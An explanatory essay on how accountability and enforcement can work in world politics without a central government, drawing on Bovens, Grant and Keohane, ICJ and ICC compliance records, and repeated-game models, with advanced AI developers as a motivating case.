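# Accountability Without a Central Enforcer: International Oversight and Advanced AI

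## What accountability and enforcement mean, and what the world lacks

Accountability is a relationship in which someone who holds power has to explain their conduct to someone else, who can question and judge them and may also be able to penalise them for a bad answer. Inside a country, parliaments, auditors, courts and elections maintain many such relationships, most of them backed by a government that can compel people to take part. States, international organisations such as the World Bank, and multinational companies make decisions that harm people far away, but no authority can summon, try or punish all of them. Scholars of law and politics have long debated how much accountability is possible without such an authority, and by what means.

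Advanced AI raises the same question. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose models, and those two governments have the most direct power over what the companies do. Someone in Kenya or Chile whose hospital or bank is harmed by a model has no say in what either government does, and their own government can usually act only on what the developer does or sells in its territory.

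### An actor, a forum and four steps

In everyday use the word "accountability" covers almost anything people like in a government. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained in 2007 that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed something much narrower. The definition turns on an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, and a forum, the person or body to which the actor must give its account. A forum might be a superior, a journalist, a parliament or a court. A relationship between the two counts as accountability when it has seven elements:

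1. There is a relationship between an actor and a particular forum. A statement addressed to the world at large does not create one.
2. The actor has an obligation to come forward. The obligation may be formal, as with a duty to testify, or informal, as with a press conference.
3. The actor must explain and justify, which takes more than propaganda or a release of figures.
4. The subject is the actor's own conduct, such as its spending, its procedures or its results.
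5. The forum can pose questions.
6. The forum can pass judgement, favourable or otherwise.
7. The actor may face consequences.

Bovens deliberately chose the loose word "consequences" because "sanctions" would exclude rewards and the ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints and recommends remedies but usually cannot impose them. He requires only that consequences be possible, not that they follow in every case, though some scholars would not require even that.

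The actor, the forum and the obligation must already be in place. The process then has four steps: the actor reports, the forum questions the actor, the forum judges, and a consequence may follow. Reporting and replying to questions together make up answerability.

Transparency is not enough for accountability, though the two are often confused. A mining company that posts its pollution figures online is being transparent, but a reader who notices that the figures omit one river has no right to an answer. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability because a forum needs information. No one is giving an account until a particular forum scrutinises that information.

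Consultation comes too early to provide accountability. The European Commission once proposed wider participation by interest groups as a way to make the European Union more accountable. Bovens objected that such groups express their wishes before a decision, when there is no conduct yet to justify or judge.

Checks that operate before a decision are also distinct from accountability. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) illustrates the difference with the United States Constitution. The president's veto is a check because it stops a bill from becoming law without the president's cooperation, while impeachment is accountability because Congress uses it against an official for something already done. The two overlap a little in practice, because an official who expects to answer for an act later may decide not to commit it.

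Enforcement means compelling an actor to comply, or imposing a sanction on it when it does not. A sanction is a penalty imposed on an actor after judging that it failed its obligations. Enforcement can complete an act of accountability, but coercion alone is not accountability. Grant and Keohane point out that states in the old European balance of power restrained one another with the threat of war. They had no agreed standards, and no one had a recognised right to judge, so this restraint was not accountability.

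### A minister at home

Suppose a transport ministry spends twice its budget on a bridge. In a parliamentary system of the kind Bovens describes, voters delegate power to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each answers to whoever delegated power to it. The ministry reports its spending. The audit office examines the accounts and asks officials for documents, and a parliamentary committee calls the minister in to explain. The audit office then publishes a finding of waste, parliament condemns the minister's handling of the project, and if someone took a bribe, a criminal court convicts them. Parliament may call for the minister's resignation, and the court can fine or imprison the person it convicted.

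The audit office can do neither. It can expose the waste and suggest improvements, but it usually has to leave the rest to parliament, which presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency. Bovens describes this as accountability "in the shadow of hierarchy", since the auditor's recommendations carry weight because someone further along the chain has power over the agency.

Accountability depends less on a central government than one might think, at least at the start. A prudent minister might publish the accounts and answer questions without any law requiring it, and an auditor needs only access and competence to reach a sound finding. Even the resignation may rest on an unwritten rule, and having to explain oneself on television is already a penalty. But with a central government, the minister cannot opt out. The law requires the minister to report and open the books, and a summons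 compels reluctant witnesses to appear. The court can judge defendants without their agreement, and if the convicted person refuses to pay the fine, officers of the state collect it. Reporting and questioning can happen voluntarily but are unreliable without that backing. Binding judgements and inescapable consequences depend on it far more heavily.

### The same steps without a government

A central government is an authority above all the actors concerned that can compel each of them. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, wrote that no coherent global government existed and that none was likely to emerge in the next few decades. That still holds two decades later. EJIL: Talk!'s *International Law* reconstructs the view of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that international law, unlike national law, lacks a legislature, courts with compulsory jurisdiction,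 and officially organised sanctions. Hart still considered it law and thought it reasonably effective.

A state's position first differs from the minister's in jurisdiction, a court's authority to hear a case. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague that settles disputes between states, can hear a dispute only if all the parties consent. All 193 UN members are parties to its statute, but that alone does not expose them to a lawsuit. Seventy-five states have accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, according to *International Law in Brief*, a bulletin of the American Society of International Law; Iceland joined them in February 2026. Even these states have accepted it only in relation to others that have done the same.

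States can also consent by joining a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction over certain types of dispute. The United Nations counts more than 300 such treaties. The Gambia used one of them, the Genocide Convention, to bring Myanmar before the court in 2019 over its treatment of the Rohingya minority. A state can consent even after the other side has filed. In the court's first case, which the United Kingdom brought over damage to its naval ships in the Corfu Channel, Albania wrote that it would appear even though it considered the application irregular. The judges treated the letter as acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, according to the ICJ's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders*.

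A state can win a judgement and still not see it carried out. According to the legal scholar Constanze Schulte, Corfu Channel is also one of the few cases in which a state openly disregarded the court's final judgement. Under the UN Charter, the winning side may turn to the Security Council, which may decide on measures if it thinks them necessary. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025) report in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* that the Council has never taken such action, and they think the veto is likely an important reason.

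The Security Council is the nearest thing the world has to a central enforcer, so it is a partial exception to everything above. It can impose sanctions and establish peacekeeping missions. But its five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, can each veto any resolution, and all five have done so (UN News, 2025). Security Council Report (2026), a research organisation that follows the Council, counted seven vetoed draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986. In April 2026, Russia and China vetoed a draft on protecting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz that eleven of the fifteen members backed, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026). The Council can therefore act against many states, but not against a permanent member or anyone a permanent member chooses to shield, so it does not meet the definition of a central government where the most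 powerful actors are concerned.

States often comply with the ICJ's decisions even though nobody enforces them. In one count that Garay and colleagues cite, states fully complied with 80 per cent of its decisions between 1946 and 1987, and with 60 per cent between 1987 and 2004. The record is weaker for provisional measures, the binding orders that the court issues while a case is still running. A 2023 estimate put compliance with these orders at around half and falling, as the court took on more high-stakes disputes. Compliance seems to weaken as the stakes for the losing state rise.

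The International Criminal Court (ICC), a separate body that tries individuals for offences such as war crimes, has a cruder form of the same difficulty because it depends on states to make its arrests. When its president, Tomoko Akane, presented the court's 2025 annual report, she said that 33 publicly known arrest warrants remained unexecuted, according to TRT World's *ICC urges member states to enforce arrest warrants for war criminals*. A powerful state has also penalised the forum itself. A year after that report, Yeni Şafak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'* described Akane's complaint that the United States had imposed sanctions on the court in October 2026, after earlier sanctions on 13 of its judges and prosecutors. It also reported that six states had given notice that they were leaving.

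### Who is entitled to judge

The world lacks an agreed public as well as a police force. Grant and Keohane argue that in a democracy, which has a defined public, abuse of power means using it against that public's interest, and that the public is entitled to call the powerful to account both because it granted the power and because it lives with the results. Neither principle can be applied globally, because no legal institution defines a global public with authority to act, and few people feel that they belong to one. In surveys from the 1990s across 70 countries, only 15 per cent of respondents identified primarily with their continent or the world as a whole.

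Grant and Keohane show that giving a say to everyone a decision affects would include too many people. Anyone who buys petrol could claim a part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and anyone who pays interest could demand a voice at the US Federal Reserve.

The World Bank illustrates the disagreement. It answers to the governments that fund it, which Keohane calls internal accountability. Its decisions may affect poor farmers in a borrowing country much more, and an obligation to them would be external accountability. Bank officials can truthfully say they are accountable, even though their critics are right that they are not accountable to the farmers. In a national democracy, elections do much to make the funders and the people affected the same group. Internationally, the two groups remain separate, and the funders tend to prevail. Companies and states pose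 an even harder problem, because nobody representing the world's population ever delegated power to them.

Grant and Keohane list seven accountability mechanisms that already operate in world politics and can work without a world government. Courts are one of them. Superiors can also dismiss subordinates inside an international organisation, member states can supervise its leadership, and funders can withhold money. Investors and customers can take their business elsewhere, peers can withdraw support, and a bad reputation can spread among people with no formal role. These mechanisms work unevenly, however, and Keohane concedes that extremely powerful states seem "virtually immune from accountability if they refuse to accept it".

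### Locating an accountability gap

*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) describes an accountability gap as a situation where no one has to answer for an outcome. The four steps make this definition more exact. A gap exists when power causes harm and the report, the questioning, the judgement or the consequence is missing. Knowing which step is missing helps because the remedies have little in common.

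Sometimes there is no report. Keohane says that where the large multilateral organisations still keep their proceedings closed, it is mainly because governments press for confidentiality. A report can also be missing because nobody can tell who should give it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, where a decision passes through so many committees and desks that no single person seems to have made it. Novelli and colleagues see much the same effect in AI systems, whose opaque and unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to trace a harmful result to the designer, the developer or the user.

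In other cases there is plenty of information but no questioning. In Keohane's judgement, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had become remarkably open by 2006, but many of the poor people living with their policies still had no means of holding them to account. Publishing more would not have helped those people much, because they needed a forum in which to question the two institutions.

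Judgement is missing when one state accuses another that has never accepted a court's jurisdiction. No one has the authority to decide the dispute, even if the facts are public and the two governments have argued over them for years.

Sometimes only the consequence is missing. In March 2022 the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. The order was binding and clear, but Russia was still attacking four years later, when AP's *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026) described the court's anniversary ceremony.

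## Whether accountability can exist without sanctions

When an arrangement lacks only consequences, some scholars call it weak accountability and others say it is not accountability at all. Novelli and colleagues take a relaxed view. They write mainly about AI but begin with a general account in which accountability serves four goals. Compliance means the actor keeps to ethical and legal standards. Report means the actor records its conduct well enough to explain and justify it. Oversight means the forum examines that information, gathers evidence and evaluates the conduct. Enforcement means determining which consequences the actor must bear, such as sanctions or prohibitions.

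In their view, an arrangement can lack one of the four and still count as accountability. Voters, for instance, often judge politicians on scarce and unreliable information, so the reporting is poor. Two other examples concern enforcement. Where there is no central government to impose sanctions, they write, accountability is "decoupled from enforcement". They give global accountability as an example, citing Grant and Keohane's 2005 article. Policy-makers can also set enforcement aside when oversight already supplies similar remedies, as when an ombudsman monitors officials and recommends improvements. For this they cite Richard Mulgan's 2003 book *Holding Power to Account*. If both claims hold, the absence of a world government is less of an obstacle to accountability than it seems.

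But "decoupled" can mean three different things. The actor may face no consequence at all, so that the process ends with the judgement. The consequence may come from somebody other than the forum, as when an inquiry criticises a company and its customers leave. Or the actor may correct its conduct while the forum is still looking into it, so that nobody has reason to punish it. Novelli and colleagues do not say which they mean. Their ombudsman example fits the third meaning, while their remark about global accountability could fit any of the three.

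If accountability can exist without consequences, a public hearing may be enough for an international body. Otherwise, the body's designers must find someone to impose consequences and make sure they have a reason to act.

### What Grant and Keohane say about sanctions

Grant and Keohane think accountability requires sanctions. In their definition, some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Accountability also requires information, and people must accept both the standards and the judge's authority. Transparency will not make up for missing sanctions. Unless someone can penalise violators fairly consistently, they write, accountability that is both effective and widely viewed as legitimate "will remain elusive".

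They infer from the lack of a central government that sanctions will have to be decentralised. They consider this quite feasible where many actors can impose sanctions and have a strong incentive to do so. Their example is international trade, where states of roughly equal power have managed to penalise one another for breaking trade rules. Some people worry that the World Trade Organization (WTO), which rules on trade disputes between states, has become too strong in this respect, because its rules can override local democratic decisions.

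Grant and Keohane's article supports the much narrower claim that global accountability is decoupled from *central* enforcement. One could defend Novelli and colleagues on the grounds that their sentence covers only cases where sanctions are impossible without a central government, but Grant and Keohane deny that the lack of a central government makes sanctions impossible.

They find that a global public entitled to impose sanctions is missing, as well as a central sanctioner. They explain this problem using two models of accountability, which differ over who may call the powerful to account. The delegation model gives this right to those who entrusted them with power, while the participation model gives it to those affected by their actions.

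Each model has a version with instructions and a version with discretion. Under delegation with instructions, an official is like an employee, who ought to do what the employer would have done. Under delegation with discretion, the official is a trustee, who should serve the purposes of the office even when that is unpopular. Judges, for example, sometimes have a duty to resist the people who appointed them. Participation with instructions is direct democracy, or the closest thing to it, with representatives who do what the people tell them. Participation with discretion becomes populism, in which a leader claims to speak for the people and repeatedly seeks their approval.

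Sanctions matter more in the versions of accountability that give leaders discretion. Nobody tells a trustee or a populist leader in advance what to decide, so most of the control has to come from what happens to them afterwards. This makes it harder to do without sanctions internationally, because the heads of large organisations, and especially the governments of powerful states, have a great deal of discretion.

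Without elections, an institution can be accountable under one model but not the other. Grant and Keohane observe that senior World Bank officials who severely antagonise the US government, such as the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, have to resign. Under the delegation model, this is how accountability should work, because the United States is one of the governments that gave the Bank its powers. Poor farmers in a borrowing country have no comparable way to remove an official.

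### Seven ways to impose a cost

Each of Grant and Keohane's seven accountability mechanisms can impose a cost on whoever holds the power.

| Mechanism | Who imposes the cost | Who bears it | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation | A subordinate official | Career opportunities |
| Supervisory | States | A multilateral organisation and its head | Freedom to act, or the head's job |
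| Fiscal | Funders | The organisation they fund | Part of its budget |
| Legal | Courts | An official or agency | Anything from some of their authority to a criminal penalty |
| Market | Investors and consumers | A company or government | Access to capital, or a higher price for it |
| Peer | Similar organisations | An organisation and its leaders | Working relationships and support |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | An individual or agency | Prestige and self-esteem |

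The first four mechanisms rely heavily on delegation, while the other three involve participation. Only the legal mechanism works much like a national court. The fiscal one can be as simple as a government withholding its dues from the United Nations. Grant and Keohane stress that market accountability is owed to actual investors and consumers, not to an abstract force. In the late 1990s, activists attacked Nike for hiring contractors that ran sweatshops. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, but a boycott could damage its brand.

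Their example of peer accountability shows what decentralised sanctions can do and how they can go wrong. In 1995 the environmental group Greenpeace demanded that Shell not dump its Brent Spar rig in the North Sea, alleging that it contained 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation. Greenpeace then had to admit that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figures. An advocacy group that raises too many false alarms loses the trust of other groups, the press and its donors, so Greenpeace had reason to care about the finding. But Shell's reputation had already suffered because of a claim that turned out to be wrong. The organisers of a boycott have no obligation to wait for the evidence, unlike a court, which normally hears the defendant before it imposes a penalty.

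The seven mechanisms constrain some actors far more than others. Grant and Keohane conclude that multilateral organisations, which critics most often call unaccountable, are probably the most constrained, because states supervise them closely and control their money. Companies with consumer brands have more to lose than anonymous ones. The informal networks through which national regulators or central bankers coordinate policy face only weak constraints, because the public is not involved and it is often unclear who gave the networks their powers.

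A poor country that depends on foreign aid may have to answer to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, though even weak states often evade their demands. Autocracies that can finance themselves are much harder to hold accountable. Iraq, for example, expelled the UN's weapons inspectors in 1998 despite the Security Council's efforts.

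The most powerful states are the least constrained from outside. They do not depend on other countries' money, and only peer pressure and reputation apply to them consistently. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that an attack would be legitimate, but the United States invaded anyway. Grant and Keohane judge that it was largely immune from sanctions that year because it had ample resources and strong support at home, and because governments had reached no firm consensus on what would have been legitimate. Grant and Keohane see the WTO as the major exception, since even powerful states have agreed to let it supervise some of their conduct.

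This ranking is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and one set of figures in the same article fits it poorly. In 2003 the research group One World Trust rated five multilateral organisations, six companies and seven non-governmental organisations (NGOs) on eight criteria. Their composite scores showed no significant difference between the three types. The ranking and the scores may be compatible, because an organisation can be strict about answering to the states above it while neglecting outsiders. Half of the criteria concerned outsiders, such as whether they could complain or obtain information, while Grant and Keohane give multilateral organisations a lot of credit for answering to states.

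Weaker states sometimes put pressure on stronger ones. When Grant and Keohane wrote in 2005, rich countries were spending seven times as much on agricultural subsidies as on development aid, and the subsidies severely harmed very poor countries. Governments of poor countries attacked the subsidies in the WTO's trade talks. This embarrassed rich governments, which struggled to reply, partly because they had spent years criticising other countries for protecting their farmers. The WTO had begun to move, haltingly, towards restricting the subsidies. Developing countries also applied pressure by refusing to make new trade agreements without concessions. Grant and Keohane call this a negotiation constraint rather than accountability, because a state that needs another's cooperation may give way without answering for its conduct.

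### When someone else imposes the consequence

Decentralised sanctions separate judging from punishing, which Bovens allows. He requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise it is only volunteering information, but the consequences can be informal and can come from someone other than the forum. His example of an informal consequence is the damage that publicity did to the public image and career of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism and corruption. She also appeared before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice.

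A national audit office or ombudsman can rely on parliament as a partner, because parliament has standing authority over the government. An international body's partner might be a funder, a group of investors or a rival state, each with its own reasons for acting or not acting. Grant and Keohane concede that sanctions remain the weak point of global accountability because only those who already have power can impose them.

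In *Accountability in an unequal world*, Rubenstein (2007) describes what she calls the standard model, on which holding an actor accountable entails sanctioning it if it fails in its obligations without a justification or excuse. On this model, weak actors cannot hold strong ones accountable, because they cannot sanction them. Since inequality seems unlikely to disappear soon, Rubenstein looks for a second-best form of accountability that keeps as many of the benefits as possible. She proposes surrogate accountability, in which a third party acts in place of the people affected. If a dam floods a valley and the villagers cannot sanction the company that built it, an NGO might investigate on their behalf, or a foreign government might cut off the project's funding.

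Rubenstein considers surrogate accountability usually inferior to the standard model, though it has some advantages and she thinks we should judge it by different criteria. Grant and Keohane's remarks on NGOs suggest one reason why. Few NGOs have clear procedures for answering to anyone beyond their members and financial contributors. Villagers cannot dismiss an NGO that speaks for them, and if it settles for a press release when they wanted their land back, they cannot overrule it. Luck also plays a large part, because outsiders may take up the most visible abuses rather than the worst ones.

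Novelli and colleagues use Rubenstein's article differently, citing it for the idea that a missing goal, such as enforcement, does not invalidate an accountability regime but "generates surrogates". In Rubenstein's own model, the surrogate acts in place of people who cannot act themselves, and may have to impose sanctions for them. Her argument therefore supports accountability in which an outsider imposes consequences, but not accountability without consequences.

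### An account with no threat behind it

Some theorists defend accountability without consequences of any kind, including those imposed by someone other than the overseer. The political scientist Andreas Schedler provided much of the vocabulary for this debate in 1999, when he divided accountability into answerability and enforcement. He defined enforcement as the capacity of overseers to punish officials who violate their duties. This division makes it possible to ask whether either part alone can count as accountability.

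In Schedler's full definition, quoted in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (Keohane 2003), A is accountable to B when A must inform B about its actions, justify them, and suffer punishment for misconduct. Keohane holds that every satisfactory definition includes both information and sanctions, at least implicitly.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Accountability* (2014) that someone can owe an account even when no sanction is planned. He distinguishes two kinds of accountability. In forensic accountability, a tribunal assesses someone's conduct against an established norm, as when a court tries a dictator. In agent accountability, an agent owes an account to the principal, the person he acts for. Waldron's example is an estate agent buying a house for a client. The agent cannot refuse to explain what he has been doing on the grounds that the client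 has no plans to dismiss him. It is her money and her business, so he owes her an account whenever she asks, even if she trusts him completely. He also cannot tell her to find out for herself, and he must try to explain things in a way she can understand.

Waldron sides with the political theorist Mark Philp, who holds that someone can owe an account when no sanction is involved. In *Delimiting Democratic Accountability*, Philp (2009) complains that theorists frequently distort the concept to suit their models and principles. James Fearon, another political scientist, objects that accountability without sanctions is hard to distinguish from moral responsibility and does not match ordinary usage. Robert Behn, a scholar of public management, adds that people who want to hold someone accountable are usually planning some kind of punishment, but Waldron thinks this oversimplifies the idea.

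The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Under Waldron's definition, the client can dismiss her agent. He denies only that the agent's duty to explain depends on whether she intends to do so. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, which is little more than Waldron already accepts.

The argument is also much weaker across borders, because it depends on there being a principal. It fits the World Bank and the member governments that created it and gave it its powers, but not a mining company and the villagers downstream, or an AI developer and a foreign hospital that its model has harmed. Neither company was acting on behalf of the villagers or the hospital. They would have to rely on forensic accountability, where Waldron accepts that talk of accountability does involve sanctions.

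Even someone who clearly owes an account of their actions may not give one. Stalin was nominally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, but Keohane remarks that any member who demanded accountability from him would not have lived long. Keohane's point is that rulers whom nobody can punish do not have to explain themselves either. If so, reporting and questioning can also fail when there are no sanctions.

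The example is extreme, and it combines two kinds of powerlessness, since the deputies could not punish Stalin and he could have them killed. A small state at the United Nations usually has only the first problem, because it can question a great power but cannot punish it. The judges of the International Criminal Court, some of whom are under US sanctions, face a milder form of the retaliation the deputies risked. Being safe enough to ask questions may matter as much to answerability as being able to penalise a bad answer.

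In *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (2005) argues that the threat of punishment can do harm. She bases this partly on an experiment that the psychologist Edward Deci published in 1971. Volunteers worked on puzzles in three sessions, and Deci paid some of them for each puzzle they completed, but only in the second session. In the third, the experimenter left the room, and those he had paid did fewer puzzles than the others. Mansbridge infers that outside incentives drive out people's own motivation, and that officials who already want to do good work will do less of it under tight control.

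Deci's experiment used puzzles and tested rewards, so its results may not apply to governments facing punishment. In an example from world politics, Grant and Keohane expected years of criticism for financing big dams to make the World Bank very reluctant to finance more, including some that would have helped people.

Mansbridge's alternative is the selection model, which applies when the agent already wants roughly what the principal wants, and the principal knows enough about the agent's motives or past conduct to be sure of it. In that case, it is more efficient to choose the agent carefully and then mostly leave them alone. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, adds that the model suits agents who face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly. A UN mediator in a civil war would be a good example.

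Accountability in this model consists of explanation. Mansbridge calls it narrative when the agent only gives reasons, and deliberative when both sides can question and respond. She suggests, for example, that a citizens' petition could force the officials behind an unpopular policy to attend a public hearing, explain themselves and answer objections.

Mansbridge limits her argument to relatively successful and uncorrupt democracies, and even there she keeps a "modicum" of monitoring and sanctioning, because a system that relies on people's integrity may otherwise unravel. Her model also assumes that someone selects the people in power. States choose who runs an international organisation and could choose for integrity, but people harmed by a foreign government or company did not choose it and may know very little about its motives. Ferejohn (2007), in *Accountability in a Global Context*,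 is sceptical of such substitutes, arguing that legal and deliberative mechanisms cannot wholly replace the accountability that voters provide in an electoral democracy.

Accountability without sanctions may appeal partly because the word "accountability" is ambiguous. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. An organisation has the virtue if it is open, fair and responsive, but the mechanism exists only if a forum can hold the organisation to account. When Novelli and colleagues explain their goal of compliance, they quote Bovens's description of the virtue. A company could have that virtue without any forum, but outsiders would have no recourse if it stopped behaving that way.

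### Correction instead of punishment

Novelli and colleagues make a stronger case with ombudsmen. They report that Mulgan's book divides accountability into information, discussion and rectification. Rectification need not involve punishment, so an ombudsman who gets a mistake corrected seems to complete the process. Yet Bovens cites the same book to support his view that the possibility of sanctions is part of what accountability means. Mulgan's book is therefore a doubtful source for the idea that accountability can exist without consequences. It fits better with the idea that correcting a mistake is one kind of consequence.

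Bovens takes much the same view, and points out that ombudsmen can be very effective at securing redress. If a pensions office wrongly stops a widow's payments, then pays her what it owes on the ombudsman's recommendation, she gains little from the office being fined as well. Mansbridge would also have ombudsmen accept complaints from groups of citizens and give them an explanation of how the problem arose, along with any redress.

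Correction may not deter misconduct when it completely replaces punishment. If the worst the pensions office faces is having to pay what it already owed, it saves money on every widow who does not complain. This matters a great deal if the office is stopping payments to balance its budget, but little if it made an honest mistake and wants to put it right.

For Novelli and colleagues, oversight includes some control over decisions before an actor takes them. An official who blocks a dangerous plan at that stage may prevent more harm than any later inquiry could remedy, but in Grant and Keohane's terms this is a check rather than accountability. Only correcting something already done, or still going on, can substitute for the last step of accountability.

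National ombudsmen also have parliament's backing. Grant and Keohane note that there is no world "ombudsman". Even with an excellent staff, one would have no parliament to turn to if a government or company ignored its findings. It would have to persuade a funder, customers or other states to act, or rely on the government or company to put things right voluntarily.

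## Why states keep agreements that nobody can force on them

An international ombudsman with no parliament to back it would depend on governments choosing to fix the problems it finds. In a review of the research, the political scientist Beth Simmons noted that even some leading sceptics about international law would admit that compliance with international obligations is fairly widespread. One explanation, which doesn't require goodwill, is that a state may keep an agreement because it would lose more later by breaking it than it would gain now, and the other parties can impose that loss themselves.

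### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two countries agree to lower their tariffs on each other's goods. Each would most like the other to keep the agreement while it goes on protecting its own farmers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and describe it with four payoffs per round, which here could be a year:

- T, the temptation, goes to a country that cheats while the other keeps the agreement.
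- R, the reward, goes to each country if both keep it.
- P, the punishment, goes to each if both cheat.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a country that keeps the agreement while the other cheats.

A country gets the most if it cheats while the other keeps its word (T), less if both keep their word (R), less still if both cheat (P), and the least if it keeps its word while the other cheats (S). *Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the values 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the countries deal with each other only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps its word, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both could have had 3.

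If two countries know which round will be their last, both will cheat in it, because neither can be punished later. Since both expect this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But cooperation can survive if neither country knows when the dealings will end. Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains one strategy that can sustain it, in which each country keeps the agreement until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round.

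Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a country values the next round's payoff compared with this round's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today. Impatience lowers δ, and so does the suspicion that the relationship may soon be over. A country that always keeps the agreement can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

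A country that cheats gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A country that values next year at least half as much as this year does at least as well by keeping its word. Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because if each country expects the other to cheat every year, neither gains by stopping alone.

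The calculation assumes that the other country reacts in the very next round. Suppose instead that cheating goes unseen for k rounds, so that the cheater collects T in all of them and P only afterwards. Its total is then

T(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + δᵏP / (1 − δ)

and the same comparison gives

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

When k = 1, this is the earlier condition. δ must be at least about 0.79 when k = 3, and at least about 0.93 when k = 10. Slow detection can therefore ruin an agreement between countries that are patient enough to keep it if they can detect violations quickly. This is why inspectors can be useful even when they have no power to punish.

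The threat fails if one act of cheating leaves the victim unable to respond. A country that permanently disarms its rival in a surprise attack could collect T in every round from then on. T / (1 − δ) is larger than R / (1 − δ) at every value of δ, so no amount of patience makes restraint the better choice. A decisive lead in AI might have the same effect. The attacker may still hold back if the attack would ruin it too, but mainly because of that damage rather than the loss of future cooperation.

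### Where the later cost comes from

Under grim trigger, the cheater's later loss comes from reciprocity, since the cheated country stops keeping its side of the bargain. *How International Law Works* (2008), by the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, adds retaliation and reputation. Thompson's review of the book describes retaliation as punishment by others, and reputation as the need to look trustworthy to find future partners. Retaliation can push the cheater's payoff below the ordinary P. If it falls from 1 to −1, the threshold for δ drops from 0.5 to about 0.33. Reputational damage also makes countries that the cheater never harmed hesitate to deal with it.

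Reciprocity suits bargains in which each side gives the other something it can take back, such as access to a market, but it suits human rights treaties badly, because governments don't respond to torture abroad by torturing their own prisoners. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) objects that none of Guzman's three incentives to comply (reputation, reciprocity and retaliation) really applies to treaties like the one that set up the ICC, and points out that Guzman himself thinks reciprocity and retaliation work poorly among many parties. Compliance would then depend mostly on reputation. George Downs and Michael Jones have argued, however, that a state has several reputations. Importers, for example, may still trust a government to honour trade deals after it has broken a human rights treaty.

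A group can also shut the offender out. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) use the title term for enforcing law without physical force, by denying those who disobey the benefits of cooperation and membership. They find it in medieval Iceland, the law of the Catholic Church, and modern international law. Their summary of the argument on Opinio Juris, also titled *Outcasting* (2011), distinguishes outcasting from mere shaming and uses the WTO as an example. The withheld benefit can differ from the one at issue in the breach, and countries other than the victim can withhold it. Several of Grant and Keohane's seven mechanisms, such as cutting off funds, could work this way.

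Outcasting requires a benefit that the group can withhold from one member while the others keep it, such as access to a market but not a stable climate. The offender must also want the benefit more than it wants to keep offending. The European Union has effectively suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia because of the war in Ukraine. When Russia tried to bring a WTO case over the EU's carbon border levy, the EU refused to hold even the preliminary talks. In EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), the EU told members that Russia could not expect better access to the EU market through WTO rules while the war lasted. The exclusion is costly to Russia, but it has not ended the war. The EU also acted on its own judgement, citing its security interests, without waiting for a WTO ruling.

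### Managing breaches or punishing them

In the repeated-game model, every breach is deliberate. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes think this is a poor guide to how states behave. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that nobody can measure the overall level of compliance, so "states generally comply" and "states cheat whenever it suits them" are competing assumptions rather than findings. Chayes and Chayes prefer the first, and their work became central to the managerial school, as its critics call it.

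On this view, most breaches have innocent causes: an ambiguous treaty, a government without the money or staff to carry it out, or economic changes that nobody controls. A ministry without a laboratory, for example, cannot measure its factories' emissions, and a fine would not help it do so. The managerial remedies are better procedures for settling disputes over what a treaty means, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Chayes and Chayes also distrust sanctions, because only major powers can impose them alone and weak countries are most likely to suffer them. Retaliation may provoke more retaliation, and the retaliating state may need the offender's support later.

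Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in a district that has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears few mistakes and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect everyone to break, so high compliance may only show that the treaties require little.

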